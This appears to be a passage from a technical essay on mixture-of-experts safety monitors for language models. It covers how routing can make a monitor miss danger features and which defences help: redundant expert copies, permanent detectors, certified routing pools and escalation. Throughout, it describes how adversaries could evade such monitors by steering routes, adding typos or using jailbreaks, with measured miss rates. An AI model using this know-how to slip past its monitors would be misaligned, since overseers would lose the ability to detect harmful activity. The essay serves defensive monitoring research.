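Ordinary routes follow content to some extent. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) examines small artificial models with 100 features and ten experts. The more features an expert represented cleanly, the less the router used it on arbitrary inputs. But when those features were present, the router's use of that expert rose far more than its use of the others, with one exception. If a monitor's router behaves similarly, the monitor will miss a danger feature less than 57% of the time on ordinary text.

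An adversary with complete control over the route could avoid the feature every time by choosing four experts that lack it, as long as at least four of the 32 do. Preventing this would take 29 copies, so that any four experts include one with the feature. Real adversaries have less control, but a low miss rate on ordinary text doesn't show how hard it is to find the inputs that still cause misses.

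### When two routes fail together

As explained earlier, two routes that each miss 5% of the time miss together 0.25% of the time if their failures are independent and 5% if they always coincide. Most real pairs would be somewhere in between. If each route misses with probability p and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

joint miss = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

A correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%. Some correlation is likely because one router chooses all the experts from the same activation, so a change of topic that lowers one expert's score may lower the other's too.

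An adversary would look for those shared failures. At a joint miss rate of 0.25%, someone trying unrelated inputs would need about 400 attempts on average to find one that both copies miss. They could then try other inputs with the same topic or style, which both copies might miss far more often. A developer should therefore put the second copy where it catches inputs that the first copy misses.

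### Checking the neighbouring bucket

Multi-probe hashing uses this idea within a single hash table. *Multi-Probe LSH* (Lv, Josephson and colleagues, 2007) starts from a hash that projects a vector onto a random line and divides the line into slots of equal width. Suppose the slots are one unit wide and a query lands at 3.1. A near neighbour outside slot 3 is probably in slot 2, which ends 0.1 away, and is much less likely to be in slot 4, which begins 0.9 away.

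The method gives each neighbouring slot a likelihood proportional to exp(−C · x²), where x is the distance to its boundary and C depends on how close the neighbour is. A bucket combines several hashes, so the search multiplies their likelihoods and checks the most likely buckets first. On 1.3 million images and 2.6 million spoken words, Lv and colleagues found over 90% of the nearest neighbours with 14 to 18 times fewer tables than ordinary LSH, and the search took a similar amount of time.

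In the earlier example with ten-bit codes, each bit of a near feature's code matches the query's 90% of the time, so the feature is in the query's own bucket 35% of the time. Another 39% of the time, it is in one of the ten buckets whose codes differ by one bit. Checking all 11 buckets cuts one table's miss rate from 65% to 26%. Four such tables miss 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for ten ordinary tables, but they check 44 buckets instead of ten, so ranking the buckets matters.

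*Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* (2015) adapts the method to searches that compare vectors by angle, as a search for features would. Its hash identifies a vector's largest coordinate by absolute value, and the extra probes try the next-largest ones, much like a router that also runs its second-choice expert.

Multi-probe hashing helps against an adversary who moves an activation just across a boundary, because the search also checks the bucket on the other side. The adversary has to move the activation far enough that several wrong buckets look more likely than the right one. But the extra buckets come from the same random draw as the first, and the method uses fewer independent tables, so an adversary who infers how one table works has fewer others to defeat. Nobody seems to have tested whether multi-probe hashing makes adaptive attacks harder or easier overall.

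### Choosing a second group that complements the first

*SOAR* (Sun, Simcha and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to indexes that divide stored vectors into groups, each with a centre. The search picks the groups whose centres have the largest inner products with the query and scores only the vectors in those groups. This resembles a monitor that picks experts with a linear router, and an SAE encoder also relies on large inner products.

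Call the stored vector x, its group's centre c and the difference between them r = x − c. For a query q, the centre's score is too low by

q · x − q · c = q · r

The search tends to miss x when this error is large, because x matches the query well but the centre of its group doesn't. Storing x in a second group helps only if that group's error is small for the same queries.

The obvious choice is the group with the second-closest centre, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose r = (1, 0) and two other groups have differences of (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.4). The first is closer, but its error is always 1.2 times the original error, so it is no use when the original group fails. SOAR picks the group with the smallest value of

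|r'|² + λ · |proj_r r'|²

where r' is the new difference, proj_r r' is the part of it parallel to r, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises that part. With λ = 1, the first candidate scores 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88 and the second scores 1.96. SOAR therefore picks the second, although it is further away.

The table shows roughly how many stored vectors each method has to read to find 95% of the 100 best matches.

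| Dataset | One group per vector | Second-closest group added | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, about 1 million word vectors | 128,000 | 136,000 | 112,000 |
| Microsoft SPACEV, 1 billion vectors | 69,000 | 47,000 | 21,000 |
| Microsoft Turing-ANNS, 1 billion vectors | 146,000 | 82,000 | 34,000 |

On the smallest dataset, storing an ordinary second copy of each vector made the search read more vectors, and SOAR reduced the number by only 12%. Feature dictionaries are closer to this size than to a billion vectors, so a monitor might gain little. SOAR increased memory use by only 8 to 17%, because it duplicates just a compressed version of each vector.

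Sun and colleagues also trained two indexes with different random seeds. The errors of these two indexes were even more strongly correlated than those of the closest and second-closest groups in one index. If SAEs behave similarly, a developer can't assume that a second Switch SAE trained with another seed will fail on different inputs.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *RAIRS*, found that storing a second copy of a vector in the ordinary way hardly reduced misses for Euclidean distance either. They instead put the second copy in a group whose centre lies on the opposite side of the vector from the first group's centre. With a storage layout that avoids scoring the same vector twice, their method answered up to 1.33 times as many queries per second as the best existing method of this type.

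Both methods assume that queries point in random directions, but an adversary's queries don't. If the differences r and r' have the same length and are at right angles, a query halfway between them produces 71% of the largest possible error in both groups at once. SOAR makes shared failures rarer, but the worst one is only 29% less severe than with parallel differences. When the differences point in opposite directions, a query that increases one error reduces the other, so the arrangement that Yang and Chen prefer should be harder to exploit, though it requires a suitable centre on the far side.

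A developer could use the same principle in a Switch SAE without retraining it:

1. Run the full encoder on a sample of saved activations.
2. Find the tokens on which the danger feature is strong but the router picks an expert without it.
3. Copy the feature's encoder weights into the expert that receives most of those tokens.

Every expert in a Switch SAE receives the same input, so a feature's weights give exactly the same score when copied to another expert. Suppose the original expert receives 95% of the relevant tokens and a second expert receives 3%. Copying the feature to the second expert reduces misses from 5% to 2% and adds 768 multiplications for each token routed there. But saved activations show only the wrong routes that have already occurred, and an adversary can look for text that is routed to a third expert.

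### Where language models keep safety-related behaviour

If dangerous inputs always activated the same few experts, a developer could run those experts on every token. Research on language models with internal experts offers some evidence on whether this is likely. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) recorded which experts Mixtral-8x7B used for ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. By Siddiky's criteria, the two groups of prompts used 216 of the 256 experts across the model's 32 layers to a similar extent, while 22 were used clearly more for harmless prompts and 18 for harmful ones. It took 176 experts to cover 80% of the routing for the harmless prompts and 174 for the harmful ones.

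Siddiky also measured how strongly each expert's router weights affected the model's prediction error. This influence was much more concentrated, especially in the last layers, but eight of the ten most influential experts were the same for both groups of prompts. Siddiky concludes that safety-related routing is spread out and does not depend on one fixed set of experts. The study is a small course project with thresholds chosen by inspection. It used only ten prompts in each group, so differences in topic could explain some of the preferences. Other studies, including *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, find that a limited set of experts has a disproportionate effect on a model's safety.

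The relevant experts can also change with the language of the prompt. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages with 128 experts per layer. They calculated a harm direction for each language by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. At layer 11 of 19, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of the five Indian languages tested.

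For each language, they also listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. To compare two languages, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Between English and the Indian languages, this overlap averaged 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 in the last layer, about what two random lists would give. The pattern was similar in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A monitor that tracked the last-layer experts listed for English would therefore miss most of those listed for Hindi. A probe on layer 11 could use nearly the same direction for both languages.

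That probe would still need testing in each language. The difference between harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. If harmless prompts score the same in every language, a threshold halfway between the two English averages would be 83 to 94% of the way to the harmful average in the Indian languages. The probe could then miss many harmful prompts in those languages.

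A language model's experts have different functions from a monitor's, so this doesn't directly show where a Switch SAE would store its danger features. But it suggests that a router trained for another purpose won't reliably gather everything related to danger in a few places.

### Detectors that always run

A developer can exempt selected features from routing by scoring them on every token. Many language models similarly have a *shared expert* that runs on every token. In each layer, the model adds the shared expert's output to those of the experts that the router picks. According to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), shared experts hold knowledge that many tokens need, so the other experts don't each have to learn it. DeepSeekMoE introduced shared experts, and Mudide and colleagues suggest trying them in SAEs.

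An SAE trained for reconstruction alone would probably fill a shared expert with frequent features such as plural nouns. This would reduce duplication but wouldn't help detect rare dangers. The developer would have to add the danger features by copying their encoder weights or training separate probes.

For activations of d numbers, M features, N experts and a features that always run, the monitor needs

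d · (N + M/N + a)

multiplications per token. The three terms are for the router, the chosen expert and the permanent detectors. On GPT-2 small with 24,576 features and 128 experts, N + M/N is 320, so ten permanent detectors add about 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B with 16 million features in 4,000 experts, N + M/N is 8,000. A thousand permanent detectors would add 12.5% to the monitor's computation, but only about 0.01% to that of the language model.

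Copying a feature into all 4,000 experts would also ensure that the monitor always scores it, but would take 4,000 times as much storage as a single copy. If the monitor ran four experts per token, it would calculate the same score four times. Permanent detectors are therefore better for any feature that the monitor must always score.

In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) tested shared experts, which always run, as a place for safety training in language models. They first looked for neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. In four models, such neurons were only 63 to 89% as dense in the shared experts as in the other experts. Meng and colleagues then trained small additions to the shared experts to favour safe answers, leaving the router and the other experts unchanged. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, both direct and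 through jailbreaks.

| Model | Direct requests, before | After | Jailbreaks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 15.6% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% | 8.5% | 70.1% | 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.1% | 31.9% | 24.0% |

The training changed at most 0.25% of each model's parameters and lowered average scores on five general benchmarks by less than one percentage point. It improved refusals in every model, but between 24% and 58% of the jailbreaks still worked. These figures measure the models' answers, not whether a monitor detected the jailbreaks. But they show that a safety component that runs on every token can still fail, because an adversary can disguise the request instead of changing the route.

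A permanent detector also removes only the misses that routing causes, not those of the detector itself. If investigators later find that another feature signals danger, the developer can copy its encoder weights into the permanent group without retraining the SAE.

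## Whether a router's choice can be guaranteed under small input changes

Permanent detectors cover only the features a developer picked in advance. For the rest of the dictionary, the monitor depends on its router, so a developer would like proof that a small change to an input can't send that input to the wrong expert. A certificate would prove this for every change up to a set size, called the *certified radius*. A test shows only that the attacks someone tried have failed.

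### A small change in text can be a large change in activation

For a linear router, the routing margin gives the exact size of the smallest activation change that can alter the router's choice. But an adversary changes the input's words, and the margin doesn't show how much a change in wording can change the activation.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far a single typo moves an activation in three language models. Each typo replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. At the affected token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. Turning a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), so the typo moved the activation by 73% to 94% of its length.

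The activation in the earlier three-number example, (1.2, 1.0, 4), has a length of about 4.3. Its routing margin was 0.14 (3% of that length) with the original router and 2.4 (56%) with the router that gives weight to the danger feature. Neither margin would be large enough to cover the movement caused by a typo. The typo might still leave the route unchanged, since most of that movement could be parallel to the boundary between routes, but the margin can't guarantee it. A certificate therefore needs a radius measured in words to be useful against someone who writes text.

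### Why a changing set of experts causes trouble

Many certification methods calculate, layer by layer, how far a change to the input can spread. They assume the model performs the same computation on every input within the certified radius. A router breaks this assumption because a small change can switch the input to another expert, to which the calculation doesn't apply.

*Randomized smoothing* avoids this by treating the whole classifier as a closed box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an input, run the classifier on each copy, and return the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed answer cannot change within the radius

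R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier, which may contain a router. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed version, so the operator has to run the classifier many times and use the majority answer. Smoothing the router alone would gain nothing if it is linear and chooses between two experts, because Cohen and colleagues show that a smoothed linear classifier is identical to the original, with the same radius.

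*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) used smoothing to certify a selection step. For each input, a smoothed selector chose between a smoothed image classifier and a more accurate one that had no certificates. An answer is certified only if both the selector and the smoothed classifier are certified, and its certified radius is the smaller of their two radii. The cascades that Mangal and colleagues broke had certified members but no certificate for the selection.

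On ImageNet, the accurate classifier alone was right on 83.4% of images, and the combination was right on 80.0%. For 28.2% of images, the combination also guaranteed the correct answer against any change of length up to 1. When the selector can't certify either choice, the system answers only if both classifiers agree. A monitor could adapt this rule by running both experts whenever the choice is uncertain and raising an alarm if either detects danger.

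### A pool that contains every choice

*CertMoE*, by Wang and colleagues, applies smoothing to language models with experts. Instead of proving that the same K experts always run, it looks for a larger pool of Z experts that is sure to contain whichever K the router picks. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with some randomly chosen words masked.
2. For each layer and each copy, find the K experts that the most tokens use. The share of copies in which expert e is among them is its smoothed routing probability, q_e.
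3. Put the Z experts with the highest q_e into the layer's pool, and calculate how many changed words the pool can tolerate.
4. Restrict the model to these pools, and use smoothing again to certify the restricted model's answer.
5. Take the smallest radius from steps 3 and 4 as the radius for the whole model.

The pool tolerates d changed words if

min q_e − max q_j > 2βΔ

where e runs over the K experts with the highest probabilities and j over the experts outside the pool. In words, the weakest of the top K experts must have a large enough lead over the strongest outsider. For a text of n words, of which each copy shows s, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

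Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

Copies that hide every changed word are the same as before, so only copies that show at least one changed word can alter the routing. β is the probability that an expert is selected in those copies. Each q can therefore rise or fall by at most βΔ.

If a text has 20 words and each copy masks 16 of them, one changed word is visible in 20% of copies. Even in the worst case, β = 1, each of the router's probabilities then moves by at most 20 percentage points. If the router gives four experts probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, expert 1 could fall to 40% while expert 2 rises to 50%, so the exact choice is not guaranteed. But expert 3 can't rise above 28%, which is still below expert 1's minimum of 40%, so either expert 1 or expert 2 will come first, and the pool of those two is certified.

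If sampling fails with probability at most α at each of L layers and at most δ at the final answer, the chance of any failure is at most Lα + δ by the *union bound*, whether or not the failures are independent. Wang and colleagues set Lα and δ to 5% each, for a total of 10%. For the 24 layers of Qwen1.5-MoE, α is then about 0.2%.

### How well the certificates held

Wang and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 100 samples each from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and AGNews, a collection of news texts on four topics. They added their method to two existing ones: RanMASK, which smooths a model by masking words, and SelfDenoise, which has a language model repair the masked text first. They then used three standard attacks to try to change each certified answer by altering no more words than the certificate allowed. The table gives the results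 on SST-2.

| Model | Smoothing method | Inputs certified, before | After | Certificates violated, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94% | 64% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SelfDenoise | 96% | 42% | 38.5% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | RanMASK | 89% | 44% | 39.3% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SelfDenoise | 86% | 22% | 39.1% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94% | 38% | 36.2% | 0% |
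| Phi-3.5-MoE | SelfDenoise | 90% | 31% | 35.6% | 0% |

In the first row, CertMoE issued 30 fewer certificates and the number violated fell from 31 to 4, so it gave up very few that had survived the attacks. With Phi and RanMASK, it issued 56 fewer, although the attacks had broken only 34. Some of the improvement may also come from smaller radii, because the attacks could then change fewer words.

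One sentence called a film "one of the most honest" about Hollywood. Replacing "honest" with "franco" broke the RanMASK certificate, while CertMoE did not certify the sentence because its routing was too unstable. Such instability is common; in two of the models, input changes altered the selected experts for more than half of the tokens.

The results on AGNews were less consistent. For Qwen with SelfDenoise, the share of violated certificates hardly moved, from 17.9% to 17.3%.

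No inputs were certified when the router had to choose exactly the same experts. For Qwen with RanMASK on SST-2, a pool of 12 of the 60 experts certified 64% of inputs, and 6.3% of the certificates were violated. Pools of 24 to 48 experts certified more inputs, but attacks violated 41% to 48% of the certificates.

A sound proof would not behave like this, because its 10% failure limit would hold for a pool of any size. The weak point is probably β and a similar factor for the final answer. These tests masked only 20% of the words, so a single changed word stayed visible in about 80% of the copies. If that word could reverse the model's answer in all of those copies, no certificate would be possible. The certificates therefore rely on both factors being small, but these depend on the altered text, which the certifier doesn't have. Wang and colleagues estimate the factors from samples instead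 of proving an upper limit.

This also makes it unclear how many of the original violations were due to routing. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the changing set of experts, but smoothing does not in principle need a fixed set. The study doesn't test the same methods on a model without experts, which would help separate the two explanations. Violations did fall on SST-2, but the certificates are better treated as evidence of stability than as proofs.

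### A certified pool in a monitor

A pool certificate works even though the monitor receives only the text the adversary sends, not the original version. If the certificate holds for the received text, it covers every text within the radius, including the original. The pool therefore contains the experts the router would have picked for the original, so a monitor that runs the whole pool runs them too.

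The number of experts run per token then grows from K to Z. For the Switch SAE on GPT-2 small with 128 experts, a pool of 20% means running 26 experts instead of one, which reduces the compute saving over the full encoder from 77-fold to about fivefold.

Finding the pool takes far more computation than running it. Wang and colleagues used 600 masked copies to certify the routing and another 600 to certify the answer, and each copy requires a run of the language model. For a dictionary of 16 million features on Llama-3.3-70B, 600 runs would take about 320 times as much computation as scoring every feature once. An operator who had enough compute to do this on live traffic could score every feature instead, and would have no reason to use a router.

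The method could still be useful before deployment. A developer could certify the routes of a few hundred dangerous texts and look for features whose routes are fragile. The developer could then copy those features into more experts or always score them.

Even a sound certificate would cover only a few replaced words. A paraphrase that changes the words throughout lies far outside the certified radius. The certificate also doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, because its distance measure compares texts position by position. The replaced words may weaken the danger feature itself without changing the router's choice, which is why CertMoE certifies the final answer separately.

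CertMoE is also limited because it certifies the pool of experts that a whole text uses most, since certifying each token's route would be too restrictive. This matters more for a monitor than for the classifiers in these tests. If only one token carries the danger feature, its expert may be used too rarely to enter the pool. The pool could then be certified without containing the expert that the monitor needs.

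### Cheaper steps without a guarantee for text

A monitor can calculate a pool of experts for small changes to the activation without sampling. It measures the routing margin between the top expert and each of the others, and also runs every expert whose margin is smaller than a chosen distance t. A change smaller than t can only switch the top expert to one in this pool, because a straight line between the two activations would have to cross the boundary between the old top expert and the new one. This is an exact form of *escalation*, the earlier idea of running extra experts when the routing margin is small.

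Covering a typo in this way would probably require running nearly all the experts. If the weight vectors of 128 experts had equal lengths and random directions in 768 dimensions, every routing boundary would typically be within about 13% of the activation's length, while the typo moved the activation by at least 73% of its length. Trained routers are not random and may have larger margins, but t would still have to be very large.

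Escalation for near ties takes much less compute. *L2R* (Yang, Togo et al., 2026) reports that the top two experts' scores were less than 0.2 apart for about 70% of tokens, even with a router designed to separate them. If a Switch SAE with 128 experts had as many near ties, running the second expert on those tokens would reduce the compute saving from 77-fold to 54-fold. Running the full encoder on them would reduce it to 1.4-fold, so the monitor should add experts one at a time.

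L2R itself is a way to make routes steadier. In a linear router, a longer activation has proportionally larger scores, and so does an expert with a longer weight vector. L2R first reduces the activation to a short vector q, of two numbers in the main tests, and compares it with a learned vector k_i for each expert:

z_i = φ(|q|) · ψ(|k_i|) · cos θ_i

Here θ_i is the angle between q and k_i. The function φ levels off for long vectors, and ψ reduces the influence of k_i's length, so the score depends mainly on direction.

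Yang and colleagues trained language models with 64 experts per layer and added a little random noise to the router's inputs. An ordinary linear router kept the same top expert for 97.4% of tokens. The figure was 98.5% both for that router with the new scoring rule and for a version of the complete L2R design. Reducing the activation to two numbers without the new rule lowered the figure to 67.3%, so most of L2R's stability comes from the scoring rule.

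The improvement is modest, and random noise is a mild test. The scores are also less stable than their limited range suggests, because a small change to a very short q can rotate it by a large angle. The upper bound on the score's sensitivity grows as 1/|q|.

An operator could also deliberately add noise so that tokens near a wall sometimes go to the expert on the other side. In the three-number example, suppose the router adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each number. If an adversary moves the activation 0.14 past the wall, it still reaches the right expert on 24% of tokens, so a long harmful answer would almost certainly set off the alarm. If the adversary moves it 0.6 past the wall, the chance falls to 0.1% per token, or about 7% over 50 tokens if the noise is independent. The noise also misroutes 24% of untampered tokens. Running both experts near the wall avoids this problem.

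Adversarial training of routers worked well on the video classifier described earlier, though mainly against the kinds of attack used in the training. Developers can instead train the experts to cope when the router chooses wrongly. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) tests this by replacing each token's best-ranked experts with middle-ranked ones. The trained model's loss increased 4.3% less than an ordinary model's. For a monitor, that would be a small gain compared with copying the danger feature into the expert likely to be chosen instead.

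Where the router reads the activation may matter more than how the router scores it. David and colleagues found that a typo's effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. Adding about three typos to each message cut a last-token probe's detection of malicious prompts from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Reading the activation after a short fixed text added to the end of the user's message reduced this loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6, while training the probe on text with errors left a loss of 3.7 points. The added text runs on a copy of the model's saved state, so it doesn't affect the answer to the user.

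A monitor that judges each message once could route from the same place. This would help most against changes near the end of a message. Even the better probes that read the whole message still lose about 3.8 points when every second word contains an error.

### How often routes change by accident

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The same text can therefore produce slightly different activations when a server processes it alongside a different number of other requests. If two experts are nearly tied, rounding could change which one runs.

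*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes without routers on activations from three language models and compared their verdicts across batch sizes and number formats. When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. At the twentieth generated token, 12.9% changed when the two runs had produced different text, but only 0.15% changed when the text matched at every token checked, so the changes came mostly from differences in the text rather than from the probes.

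The different text came from near ties in the model's choice of its next token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size altered 2.1% of first generated tokens but 0.14% of probe verdicts on the same activations. A probe makes one yes-or-no decision, usually by a wide margin, while the model picks from about 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often close. Khatri did not test routers, but a router picks from dozens or thousands of experts, so its rate of accidental changes may lie between these two figures.

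The rounding differences in bfloat16 were about 1% of the activation's length. If they pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, they would typically move an activation towards a given wall by only 0.04% of its length. Khatri found that they are larger in the directions where activations vary most, so the real movement could be greater. Even so, running the second expert only in extremely close cases would be enough to make these differences harmless.

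Routing changes are much more common in mixture-of-experts language models. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the same text was passed through two software systems that run Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of routing choices differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. These figures probably overstate the problem for a monitor. Qwen3 picks eight experts at a time, which makes a tie at the cutoff more likely. A changed route in one layer also alters the inputs to every later router, which cannot happen in a monitor with one router on a model without experts.

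If the monitored model itself has experts, small numerical changes can alter its routes and therefore the activations the monitor reads. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, changed only how DeepSeek-V4-Flash added up its experts' outputs. Three of the four rounding schemes altered later routes in all 192 trials, and the fourth altered none. Zhu introduced these differences deliberately, so the experiment shows that they can change a model's routes but not how often they do so in normal use.

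Rounding can also affect which experts training produces. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in how the computation is divided among processors. A difference in the last digit was enough to reverse a near tie between experts, and the resulting model differed from the original about 80% as much as a model trained from a new random seed did. A model without experts hardly changed under the same high-precision arithmetic. A developer who retrains a routed monitor should therefore repeat the routing tests, even if the data and settings are the same. An outsider who trains a copy from a published recipe may also get different routes from the operator's.

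Accidental changes make misses harder to investigate, because a second run of the same text may use another expert. Ma and colleagues solve a similar problem in training by recording which experts ran and reusing them. This brought the difference between the two software systems close to the difference seen in a model without experts, and slowed training by 3.45%. A monitor could record which expert it used for each token, so that an investigator could reproduce the original verdict and then run the experts it skipped.
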